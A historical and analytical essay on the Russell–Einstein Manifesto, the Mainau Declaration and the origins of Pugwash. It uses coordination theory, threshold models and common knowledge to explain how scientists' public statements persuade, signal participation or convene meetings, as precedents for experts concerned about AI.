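# The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the Mainau Declaration and Pugwash as precedents for expert coordination

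## The hydrogen bomb and the scientists' position in 1954

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto is a public warning about nuclear war that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote and Albert Einstein signed days before he died. Russell read it to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Within a week, a group of Nobel laureates on the island of Mainau, in Lake Constance, issued their own warning, the Mainau Declaration. The manifesto also called on scientists to meet, and in July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War did so in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The conferences that grew out of that meeting are still named after the village.

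The hydrogen bomb was only a few years old when these warnings were issued. The Hiroshima bomb of August 1945 worked by fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits into two roughly equal parts, releasing energy and neutrons that split further nuclei. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, in which nuclei of very light elements join. Hodgson's *The Hydrogen Bomb* explains the difference to lay readers as breaking up large nuclei and sticking together small ones. Fusion needs an enormous temperature to start, so a hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb to ignite the fusion. Adding fusion allows a much more powerful explosion. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of 15 kilotons (15,000 tons) of TNT, and the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in March 1954 had the force of 15 megatons, a thousand times as much.

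### The Bikini test

That test, code-named Castle Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), its planners had expected 6 megatons. The device stood on an islet in a coral reef, and the explosion dug a mile-wide crater and threw the debris into the stratosphere. The debris came down as fallout, the radioactive material that settles to the ground after a nuclear explosion. It made people severely ill on Rongelap, 110 miles away, and American forces evacuated 236 islanders.

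Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Fukuryu Maru, or Lucky Dragon. The boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and nobody had warned its 23 men. The US Navy had drawn the area to keep observers away from the test, not to protect health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens. At the time of the test, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, allowed its own staff 3.9. One of the men, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later wrote that radiation killed him. The National Security Archive more cautiously attributes his death to liver ailments that the radiation may have made worse.

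The test became public only because the boat returned to port, on 14 March. The Japanese press worked out what had happened, and the Commission at first called the test "routine", as the magazine Distillations recounts. At the end of the month the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave a generally misleading press conference, but he let slip that a hydrogen bomb could be made large enough to destroy any city. American specialists in Japan would not tell the crew's doctors what the ash contained. The composition of ash reveals how a bomb works, so weapon designers had reason to be nervous about it. An article from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes how the British learned the key to hydrogen-bomb design from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955.

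Rotblat did something similar with the ash from the Lucky Dragon. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and by 1954 he was studying the biological effects of radiation in London. On 13 April 1954 he explained the hydrogen bomb on a BBC television programme, where he also met Russell. Rotblat (1998) writes in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that he gave the official account that evening and later regretted it.

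In the official account, the bomb had two stages, a fission explosion and the fusion it ignited. The dangerous radioactivity in fallout comes mostly from the fragments of split nuclei. If fission happened only in the trigger, a bomb with a thousand times the blast and heat of the Hiroshima bomb would leave only a little more radioactivity, and so would be what people then called a "clean" bomb.

A few months later Rotblat met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist who had measured the radioactivity on the boat. Nishiwaki's measurements were inconsistent with a clean bomb, and Rotblat gradually concluded that the bomb must have had a third stage. He reasoned that it contained layers of uranium-238, a common form of uranium that does not sustain a chain reaction by itself but splits when hit by the very fast neutrons that fusion produces. The sequence was therefore fission, fusion, fission,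 and the last step raised the radioactivity by nearly the same factor as the blast. When the Commission issued a statement implying that fallout from tests was no danger to health, Rotblat published his analysis. He says that the British government tried to stop him and that the press made a sensation of it.

Other sources support the physics in Rotblat's account. In *Radiological Hazards*, published in Nature in May 1955, Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's main atomic research establishment, wrote that a hydrogen bomb makes 100 to 1,000 times more radioactive products than an atom bomb. A secret Soviet study, *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb* (Emanuel, 1955), also arrived at a fission-fusion-fission sequence, although Soviet weapon scientists knew Rotblat's article and their agreement may owe something to it. The only evidence of the attempt to suppress the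 article is Rotblat's own account, given four decades later.

Physicists were in an unusual position, because one with no official post in the matter could use measurements from a fishing boat to correct what two governments were telling their citizens about the hydrogen bomb. American physicists were restless too. Time's *The Unmentionable Subject* reported that officials would not discuss the bomb's after-effects, and that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American scientists' own journal on nuclear policy, had attacked the blackout in an editorial headed "People Must Know". Rotblat kept Russell informed of his investigation, and in December 1954 Russell warned a mass audience of the danger in a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril".

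### The appeals of 1945

Scientists had tried to use their knowledge this way before, with little success. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the US Secretary of War about what would follow if America used one. James Franck chaired the group. Its members included Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text and later edited the Bulletin.

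*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that only an international agreement could keep the United States safe. Secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts since 1940. The United States could not monopolize uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was bound to have some. A larger stockpile would not bring safety either, because striking first gave such a great advantage that an enemy who felt outmatched might be tempted to do it. An agreement would require trust, which a surprise attack on a Japanese city might destroy, so the committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

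The Franck Report of June 1945 was nearly right about the arms race. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to Rotblat, American leaders had expected it to take decades.

Five days after the date of the Franck Report, the four other physicists on the government's scientific panel gave the opposite advice. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The other two members were Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was built. The panel admitted that their fellow scientists disagreed among themselves, and said that they had no special competence in political and military questions. The Franck Report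 was right, but an official who preferred to ignore it could cite physicists who were at least as eminent.

In July Szilard circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy project scientists signed it. Oppenheimer advised against circulating it at Los Alamos, and no one there signed it. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombs fell. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, responded by looking for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act.

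Opinion at Chicago was more divided than the bomb's eventual use suggests. The laboratory's director polled 150 scientists that summer, and only 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender with the fewest Allied deaths. The largest group, 46 per cent, wanted a demonstration in Japan first and full use only if that failed. All of this was secret, so newspapers could not print the report or the petition, and a physicist at another site could not find out how many colleagues agreed with him. The public could not read the petition in full until 1963.

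After the war, the scientists organised openly. Several American groups merged into the Federation of American Scientists, and a smaller British body, the Atomic Scientists' Association, followed in 1946. Both pressed for international control of atomic energy, but the United Nations failed to agree on any. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that once Britain had decided to build its own bomb, vice presidents of the British association who were close to the government put a virtual veto on anti-nuclear statements.

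### How "peace" became a suspect word

The next appeal was widely publicized. In March 1950 the World Peace Congress, at a meeting of its permanent committee in Stockholm, asked all people of good will to sign a short text. It demanded a ban on atomic weapons, with strict international control to enforce it, and declared that any government that used such weapons first would be a war criminal. The committee's president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French nuclear physicist, Nobel laureate and communist. He later announced 273,470,566 signatures, about one for every eight people alive.

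The best-known breakdown of that number comes from a hostile source, the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged communists for the US House of Representatives. Its *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* (1951), subtitled "A Campaign to Disarm and Defeat the United States", uses Joliot-Curie's figures. In the Soviet Union, 115 million of 193 million people had supposedly signed. In East Germany, 17 million of 18.5 million had, which must include many children. The United States supplied 1.35 million names and Britain 790,277. The committee calculated that 86 per cent of the total came from communist states, where refusing to sign meant defying the government. Coercion does not explain everything, since France and Italy, both with large communist parties, contributed millions of names each. But with most of the signatures coming from countries where nobody could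 safely refuse, a Western reader could learn very little from the total about what the signers thought.

The appeal called for international control, as Franck's group had, and its text was not especially communist. American critics complained that it singled out the one weapon in which the United States was ahead, ignored the size of the Soviet army, and came from a movement backed by the Soviet Union, which had blocked a United Nations plan for inspecting atomic plants. Three months after the launch, North Korea invaded the South. The House committee called the appeal a smoke screen for the invasion on little more evidence than the dates, but the coincidence was still ruinous for the appeal.

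The State Department took the appeal seriously because its wording was hard to oppose. In a confidential September telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1950), James Webb worried that Moscow would bring a milder version to the United Nations General Assembly that friendly delegations would find difficult to vote down. In public, his superior, Dean Acheson, called the Soviet peace campaign a "Trojan dove".

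The British government then barred Joliot-Curie from entering the country for the Sheffield peace congress, which Prime Minister Clement Attlee had called a "bogus forum". In February 1951 an American grand jury indicted the small New York office that had distributed the Stockholm petition, along with its chairman, the 82-year-old scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, for failing to register as foreign agents, a charge that carried up to five years in prison. A judge acquitted the defendants later that year, after the office had closed.

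The House committee devoted a chapter to scientists, "Subversion of Scientists Through the 'Peace' Movement". It profiled the chemist Linus Pauling at length, listing the meetings he had sponsored and the statements he had signed. It even noted that a World Peace Congress magazine had praised Einstein and Szilard, as if this were evidence. In February 1952 the State Department refused Pauling a passport, saying his travel "would not be in the best interests of the United States". The refusal was especially odd because the Soviet Academy of Sciences had recently condemned his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism, as Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)* records. Two years later he was still fighting for permission to travel, and passport delays made him miss a scientific congress in India.

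The committee called the organisations it was hunting "fronts", meaning that they looked independent but served a government or party, in this case the Communist Party. Such organisations existed, and so did Soviet spies among physicists. Klaus Fuchs had passed Moscow detailed information about the Nagasaki bomb. The charge was so damaging to honest people because it was based on association, and a scientist's own reasons for signing hardly counted compared with who else had signed. Rotblat remembers that during McCarthyism, the campaign against suspected communists named after Senator Joseph McCarthy, anyone in the West who would sit down with Soviet scientists to discuss disarmament risked being branded a fellow traveller. People who could not possibly be described that way were called dupes instead.

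Even one communist signature on a new appeal would make it riskier for everyone else to sign, and might scare off the cautious and conservative scientists whose names would have the most influence in Washington. But without communists, the appeal would look like one more Western document, and its signatories could hardly claim to speak for people on both sides of the Cold War.

### Contact across the Iron Curtain

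Holding a meeting was harder than gathering a list of names, because Soviet scientists had to be free to attend. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had been corresponding about an international conference of scientists on behalf of the British and American associations, and they saw early that it would be pointless without Soviet participants. Rotblat writes that their participation was impossible under Stalin, since Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations. Some Westerners did travel east, including the British physicist J. D. Bernal, who spoke at a peace conference in Moscow in 1949. But he used his speech to praise Stalin as the protector of peace and science, and Rotblat and Rabinowitch wanted a different kind of exchange.

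Rotblat recalled that preparations for a conference including Soviet scientists began soon after Stalin died in March 1953. By 1955 he and Rabinowitch had an agenda but no conference, and he dates actual contact to the middle of the decade, so Stalin's death made a meeting possible but did not bring one about. This is one participant's account, written long afterwards, but it fits what is known of the period. In 1954, physicists in the West had alarming and fairly solid knowledge of what the new bomb would do, a history of failed appeals, and good personal reasons not to sign another.

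Several of them signed in 1955 anyway. Their statements may have mattered because they changed what people believed, showed other scientists who was willing to speak, or brought together people who would not otherwise have met. Which of these explanations is right affects what experts worried about artificial intelligence can expect from their own public statements.

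## Three ways a public statement can work

A public statement can work through persuasion, as a participation signal, or through convening. Persuasion changes what people believe about the danger or the remedy. A physicist who read a warning about the hydrogen bomb in a newspaper in July 1955, for example, might have learned something about fallout. A participation signal is a public act that changes what people expect about who else, and how many, will speak or act. A colleague who had followed the Lucky Dragon affair from the start might have learned nothing about fallout but still noticed, perhaps with relief, who had signed. Convening brings about a meeting or organisation by naming it as the next step and attracting people and money to it. Another reader might have seen that the signatories wanted scientists to meet, and offered to attend the meeting or pay for it.

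One statement can have all three effects, even on the same reader, but each depends on different things. To persuade, a statement must tell its audience something new and credible. A participation signal can repeat what people already know, provided that the signatories' names are public and people care about them. To convene people, a statement only has to reach the right few readers. A warning that didn't change public opinion could still lead to a conference if it reached one donor and twenty scientists.

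### Knowing what other people know

A public statement can change people's conduct without telling them anything new about its subject. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *From Game Theory to Gossip*, a summary of his 2025 book on common knowledge, explains this with Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes. Every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, so the boy who blurts it out tells them nothing new about the clothes. But everyone hears him and knows that the others have heard him too, and the crowd's deference turns into ridicule.

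Before the boy spoke, the onlookers had shared knowledge. Everyone knew the fact, but each may have been unsure whether the others knew it. Afterwards they had common knowledge, meaning everyone knew the fact, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on without end.

The "so on" matters, as an example in Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) shows. Two colleagues are on a packed bus, separated by the crowd, when an acquaintance on the pavement shouts to both of them to come for a drink. Each would enjoy it, but only if the other comes too. If one colleague cannot tell whether the other heard, she stays on the bus. If she sees him look up, she knows he heard, but she may not be able to tell whether he saw her. In that case, he may think she missed the shout and stay on board, so she stays too. If their eyes meet, both get off.

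This is a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if others do. The philosopher David Lewis gives several examples in *Convention* (1969). When a telephone call drops, one person has to ring back while the other waits. Two people rowing a boat have to match each other's rhythm. The example closest to the scientists' position is the stag hunt, which Lewis takes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch rabbits separately and eat badly, or catch a stag together and eat well, but if even one hunter goes after a rabbit, the stag escapes.

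Lewis calls a combination of choices an equilibrium if nobody could have done better by changing only their own choice. The stag hunt has two obvious equilibria: everybody hunts the stag, or everybody chases rabbits. A group can therefore go on eating rabbits even though every member would prefer the stag and nobody is making a mistake. Scientists who would all like to speak out together could stay silent for the same reason.

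Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reproduces and analyses Lewis's definition of common knowledge. Under this definition, a state of affairs is a basis for common knowledge of a fact in a group if it meets three conditions. First, everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds. Second, it gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe that it holds. Third, it gives everyone reason to believe the fact. The definition does not require people to think through an endless series of who knows what, which nobody can do.

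A report on the front page of a national newspaper comes close to meeting these conditions. A reader can learn from it who signed and can assume that colleagues saw it too. If the colleagues reason in roughly the same way, anyone who needs the higher levels can work them out. Nobody has to hold the whole series in mind, because the definition concerns reasons to believe. Vromen also notes that Lewis came to regret the name "common knowledge", because what people have reason to believe in this way may be false.

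The Stockholm Appeal's signature total was very public, but it failed the third condition because it gave Western readers little reason to believe that the signers were willing.

### The threshold rule

People differ in how many others must act before they will join in. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this difference in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with a riot as his main example. A person's threshold is the proportion of the crowd he would have to see rioting before he joined. An instigator has a threshold of zero, a cautious citizen may have one of 80 or 90 per cent, and some people would never join.

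A person's threshold is the point at which, as they see it, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics. Granovetter meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others make it. For instance, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike than teachers with it. A physicist who needed a passport or a security clearance in 1954 was in much the same position as a teacher without tenure.

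For a public statement it is convenient to count people rather than proportions, and to count the people someone expects as well as those already visible. A threshold is then the number of others a person must expect to act before acting too. An expert speaks out if

E ≥ T

where E is the number of other speakers whom the expert expects and T is the expert's threshold. Persuasion lowers T, because someone who comes to think the danger greater will usually accept more personal risk to warn of it. A participation signal raises E and leaves T alone. Convening does not appear in the inequality. It creates something new to take part in, with thresholds of its own.

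Granovetter's rioters respond to what they see, so most of them can only follow, whereas people who respond to what they expect can act before anyone else has. The economist Timur Kuran made expectations central to a model of revolution in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Each person in the model has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which they show to others. Kuran calls the gap between them "preference falsification".

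Two things determine which side people take in public. Siding with the opposition becomes more rewarding as the share of society expected to side with it grows. People also lose some of their integrity when they profess a view they don't hold, and they lose more the further that view is from what they really think. The people who privately oppose the government most strongly therefore come out against it first, and each person who does so makes it easier for the next. A slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that seemed secure a month before.

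Kuran's most detailed case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. Afterwards, the revolution looked inevitable to almost everyone. Hidden preferences would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone does not prove Kuran's model right, because bad intelligence work or a real change in public opinion in 1978 would produce it too.

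Kuran's model also leaves out silence, an option that mattered a great deal to scientists. Everyone in the model ends up siding publicly with the government or the opposition. A physicist in 1954 could keep quiet, which compromises integrity less than lying does. Agreement among scientists could therefore probably stay hidden longer.

### Ten experts

Suppose ten experts all consider a danger serious, but each will speak publicly only after a certain number of the others have. If their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the expert with threshold 0 speaks and nobody follows, because nobody has a threshold of 1. To a journalist, this would look like one alarmist and nine unworried colleagues.

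If the three experts with the lowest thresholds publish a joint statement, the two with threshold 2 each have two companions, which is enough. The expert with threshold 3 sees three names and joins. That makes four, which is enough for the expert with threshold 4, and so on until the last expert, who needs nine others, joins. All ten have then spoken out without anyone changing their view of the danger.

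Persuasion can produce the same result. Suppose a private conversation convinces one of the experts with threshold 2 that the danger is worse than he thought, and his threshold falls to 1. He now follows the first speaker, the remaining expert with threshold 2 follows them both, and the others join as before. A historian who knew only that one expert was speaking out in spring and ten were in autumn could not tell whether a joint statement or a private conversation had caused the increase.

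| What happens | Average threshold | Experts who speak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each waits to see others | 4.6 | 1 |
| The three with the lowest thresholds publish together | 4.6 | 10 |
| One expert's threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| The seven highest thresholds all fall to 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

In the last row, seven reluctant experts have become much more willing to speak, but there is still nobody to follow the first speaker. A single additional voice would now bring in all the others at once, so it would be a mistake to judge the effort a failure by counting voices.

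The example is a small version of one of Granovetter's. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, everyone riots. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one person does. He suggests that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

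Such jumps can happen without a carefully placed gap. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, although the average threshold was still 25.

In the ten-expert example, people join one after another, and each only has to see how many have already spoken. If they all had to decide at once, such as whether to stay away from a laboratory on a given day, they could not wait and count. Suppose the three experts with the lowest thresholds have publicly committed themselves, and everyone knows everyone's threshold. The expert with threshold 3 only needs to know of the commitment. The expert with threshold 4 must also know that the expert with threshold 3 knows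 of it, and the expert with threshold 5 must know that the expert with threshold 4 knows this. The expert with threshold 9 needs seven levels of such knowledge. A private letter to each of the ten would supply only the first level, but a public announcement that they all watched together would supply all seven.

Experts also give some names more weight than others. Granovetter describes a man who will join a riot once 50 per cent of the crowd is rioting. In a crowd of 100 with 48 rioters, he stays out if they are all strangers. But if he knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, he in effect sees 63 rioters among 120 people, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. Some names can also discourage people from joining, as they did for several of the scientists who refused to sign in 1955.

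The example shows that a small public act could have had a large effect without changing anyone's beliefs, and that we could not tell from a list of who eventually spoke whether it did. It does not show that scientists in 1955 had thresholds like these. Granovetter admits that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that inferring them from the order in which people acted is tautological.

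### Telling the effects apart

Before crediting a statement with any effect, a historian has to rule out a common outside cause. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when people on a street all put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower, they are responding to the rain and not to one another. The Bikini test frightened many scientists at about the same time, and some of them would have spoken out whatever their colleagues did. The two warnings of July 1955 came within a week of each other, which could mean that one influenced the other or that both groups were reacting to the same bomb. Granovetter accepts that a threshold model explains little where most people would act regardless of others, or would never act at all.

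A public statement can do little to persuade people who already believe what it says. By the summer of 1955 a physicist could have read Rotblat's analysis of the Bikini bomb and Cockcroft's figures in Nature, so a general warning was unlikely to teach physicists much about radioactivity, though newspaper readers had more to learn. The warning might still have changed physicists' minds about the remedy, for example about whether talks with Soviet scientists were worth attempting.

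Ideally one would measure both what people believed and what they thought others believed, because the two can differ widely. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent thought that most white people in their area did. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A statement that changed people's estimates of what others believed, but not their own beliefs, would be working as a participation signal. The 1945 poll at Chicago recorded only respondents' own beliefs.

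Another test is whether making the information public had an effect beyond that of the information itself. During the 1996 Republican primary, a firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesman defended the calls by saying they matched the campaign's television advertisements. As Chwe points out, someone who took such a call had little idea whether anyone else had received one, while someone who saw the advertisement knew that other people were watching it. Similarly, people who receive an email can see who else received it if the sender copies everyone openly, but not if the sender uses blind copy.

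Governments seem to understand this well. When Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, major riots followed. Later the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk without knowing how many others had noticed. Pinker tells a Soviet joke in which the KGB arrest a man for handing out leaflets and then discover that the leaflets are blank. The man explains that he doesn't need to write anything because it is so obvious. In 2022 Russian police arrested a woman for holding up a blank sign.

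Experiments also support this. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, more participants risked working together after a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than after a messenger had told both partners. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people infer many levels of mutual knowledge far more readily from public events than from private information.

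For the scientists, the natural comparison is between a private memorandum and a public statement with much the same content. The comparison is imperfect because a public statement also reaches more people and may persuade more of them. Chwe concedes that publicity and content cannot be fully separated, and discusses a television advertisement about nuclear war that shows why, Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" commercial of 1964. In it, a girl counts the petals of a flower, and her counting gives way to a countdown and a nuclear explosion. The advertisement never mentioned Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, but its creator, Tony Schwartz, said that it brought out a fear of Goldwater that viewers already had. Chwe adds that each viewer would realise that others were reacting in the same way, so the fear became common knowledge. This is plausible, but it rests on Schwartz's account of his own success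 and on Chwe's reasoning about what viewers would infer.

The most direct evidence for a participation signal would be people who already agreed with the statement and changed only their conduct. One example would be a chemist who called for an end to nuclear tests in letters from 1954, said nothing in public that year, and began lecturing on the subject a month after the statement appeared. Persuasion would be a poor explanation for that change. Researchers would still need to check that speaking had not become safer for an unrelated reason, such as looser passport rules or a new employer, since either would lower the chemist's threshold.

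The letters would need to date from the time. Kuran argues that people read trends revealed by later events back into the past, and a scientist who joined late and became proud of it may sincerely remember having agreed from the beginning. Memoirs written decades later, which make up a good part of the record on Pugwash, are therefore weak evidence of when a scientist came to agree.

Another test is whether people's decisions to sign depended on who else had signed. Some people reply to an invitation by asking for the list of names. Others agree only if a certain colleague does too, or withdraw when they learn that a certain person has signed. This correspondence often survives because somebody has to collect the signatures, and it records the decision as it was being made. It is probably the best available evidence that a statement's names mattered apart from its arguments.

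Convening is the easiest of the three to trace, because it leaves invitations, cheques and attendance lists. It is harder to establish what would have happened without the statement. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had an agenda for a conference by 1955. The statement had a large effect if they could not have attracted Soviet participants or a donor without it, but very little if they would have held the conference anyway.

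An intermediate possibility is that people on several sides wanted to meet but had no agreed occasion. In Lewis's simplest coordination problem, two people want to meet and hardly care where, but fail unless they choose the same place. A statement can help by naming the occasion, and a regular meeting can keep helping for years. Chwe recounts that the Nikolai Church in Leipzig held prayers for peace every Monday from 1982. For years the demonstrations that followed drew fewer than a thousand people. In October 1989 as many as 325,000 came, and nobody had to tell them when or where to gather.

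### When a name is also evidence

A serious objection to relying on whether people asked who else had signed is that the names can also be evidence for the text. A reader who cannot judge the physics may reasonably find a warning more credible because a good physicist endorses it. Someone who signs after seeing the list may have done so because the names made signing feel safer or because they made the text more believable.

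A calculation shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and an expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. The reader updates by multiplying the odds by 3, which is called the likelihood ratio. One endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. A second expert who judges independently raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But a second expert who merely copies the first would follow the first whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio of that endorsement is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

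Even partial copying can make a second endorsement much weaker evidence. Suppose experts endorse 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and the second expert copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half. Once the first has endorsed a claim, the second endorses it 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 60 per cent if it is false. The second endorsement's likelihood ratio is therefore only 4/3, and it raises the odds that the claim is true from 3 to 1 to just 4 to 1.

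This is why agreement between political opponents counts for more than the same number of names from one camp. A communist and a conservative are unlikely to take their opinions from each other, and if one has a motive to exaggerate, the other probably doesn't share it. If both endorse a warning, the second name adds most of the evidence it would provide on its own. A hesitant colleague can also see from the two names what sort of people are willing to sign. Cross-bloc agreement is therefore both evidence and a participation signal, and a letter saying "I signed when I saw that both sides had" does not show which mattered to its writer.

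However, experts who disagree politically do not necessarily reach their factual conclusions independently. The Soviet study that agreed with Rotblat about the Bikini bomb, for example, may have drawn partly on his article. Experts who trust the same measurements can make the same mistake.

Safety in numbers also weakens a statement as evidence, because the more a signature depends on earlier ones, the safer it is to give and the less evidence it adds. If ten experts endorsed a claim independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds would be 59,049 to 1. An outsider who suspects that most of them waited for others to sign first will put the odds far lower. In the ten-expert example, this suspicion would be unfair because all ten believe in the danger, but the outsider cannot know that.

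The test can still be useful if one looks at which names influenced people and how they learned of them. Suppose a nuclear physicist hesitated until a well-known conservative with no scientific training had signed. The conservative could offer protection but hardly any information about fallout. Or suppose the physicist had already heard in confidence that an eminent colleague agreed with the warning, stayed silent, and signed only when the colleague's name appeared in print. A confidential opinion offers no protection, but it provides much of the evidence that a public one does. It doesn't provide quite all of it, because people may be more careful about what they sign publicly. A case like that would still point fairly clearly to a participation signal.

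### What there is to join

So far, "speaking out" has covered several kinds of participation. A scientist can sign a statement, speak in public, attend a meeting with people from the other side, or refuse to work on weapons. Governments can also restrain themselves. The same scientist may have a low threshold for one of these actions and a very high one for another, so evidence that a statement produced signatures is not evidence that it led scientists to refuse weapons work.

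Signing is the easiest way for a scientist to take part, because it takes a few minutes, somebody else has written the text, and the other names offer some protection. Public speaking exposes a scientist more, because the speaker has to answer questions alone and cannot point to a committee. It is also a longer commitment, and a scientist who is willing to sign once may not want to become a campaigner.

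Whether a meeting is worth attending depends less on how many others come than on who they are. A meeting of twenty American physicists would not have created contact across the Iron Curtain. Scientists also needed permission to travel, as Pauling's passport troubles showed, and a Soviet scientist needed his government's consent. A public statement could make such scientists more eager to attend without enabling any of them to travel.

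Refusing weapons work can end a person's career, and here safety in numbers may not work at all. Chwe distinguishes coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which each person prefers to leave the effort to others, whatever the others do. A physicist might sincerely want bomb research to stop and still prefer that other people resign. If many did resign, the laboratory might offer more to those who stayed. For that physicist, news of other refusals raises E, but E never reaches T. Other physicists would gladly refuse if enough colleagues joined them, so they face a coordination problem. Most laboratories presumably have both kinds.

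Restraint by governments raises the same question with more at stake. If each government prefers mutual restraint to arming while the other holds back, they are in a stag hunt, and each mainly lacks assurance about the other. Common knowledge that both understand the danger could then help, but it is not enough if each would rather be armed whatever the other does. The Franck committee feared that a great advantage in striking first would tempt a nervous enemy, which suggests how a government that at first preferred mutual restraint could come to prefer being armed regardless.

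A government's decision also depends on what it expects other governments to do. Washington cannot learn what Moscow will do from ten thousand physicists' signatures, although the signatures may persuade officials or voters, or lead to a meeting where one side learns the other's intentions. Chwe notes that solving a free-rider problem requires changing people's motives, through penalties or through repeated dealings in which anyone who cheats loses later cooperation. For nuclear weapons, that would mean inspection and some response to violations. Setting up the penalties is itself a coordination problem, since each party usually wants to help enforce them only if the others do.

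## How the Russell–Einstein Manifesto was written and signed

Before he organised scientists, Russell wanted to warn the general public. In 1954, at 82, he hoped to read part of his latest book on BBC radio. The BBC would not broadcast anything already in print, so he wrote a new talk. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalled throwing away a feeble first draft and then arguing with BBC staff who feared that he would bore and frighten people. They proposed that he debate a cheerful young footballer instead. He refused, and on 23 December he gave "Man's Peril" alone. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* puts the audience at more than six million, and Nickerson's *Taking a Stand* (2013) puts it at seven million.

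In the talk, Russell described what scientists and military strategists expected from a war with hydrogen bombs, and he closed by appealing to his listeners as human beings. His one practical proposal, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, was that one or more neutral states should set up a scientific commission to find out what such a war would do. The manifesto grew out of the letters people sent him afterwards.

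### From a warning to a joint declaration

Max Born, a German physicist who had just received a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum mechanics, wrote to Russell on 21 January 1955. Born had never taken an active part in nuclear physics, but he felt responsible for what physicists had collectively done. He thought "Man's Peril" was "only a general warning" and that physicists should suggest something more positive. He proposed a statement by an international group of Nobel laureates and named eighteen physicists who might sign it, four of whom eventually signed the manifesto. Nickerson, following Sandra Butcher's 2005 history of the manifesto, credits Born with setting Russell on this course. Russell's own accounts of how the idea arose do not mention Born's letter.

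Born already agreed with Russell about the danger, and he acted within a month of the broadcast, which suggests that hearing someone else speak out mattered to him. But he also told Russell he had wanted to do something for peace since hearing about the prize only the previous autumn, so the prize may have moved him as much as the broadcast did.

Russell at first doubted that a statement by scientists would be any use. Bone (2001), in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, quotes a December letter in which he predicted that it would carry no weight in Russia unless only communists and fellow travellers signed it. He wanted neutral governments to approach both blocs simultaneously to bring them to negotiate. In February he lunched with Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, and came away hopeful. Then he met Homi Bhabha, India's leading official scientist,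 who had deep doubts about any manifesto or conference. The Indian government backed away late in March. Bone thinks that until then Russell considered the Indian scheme more promising than the manifesto.

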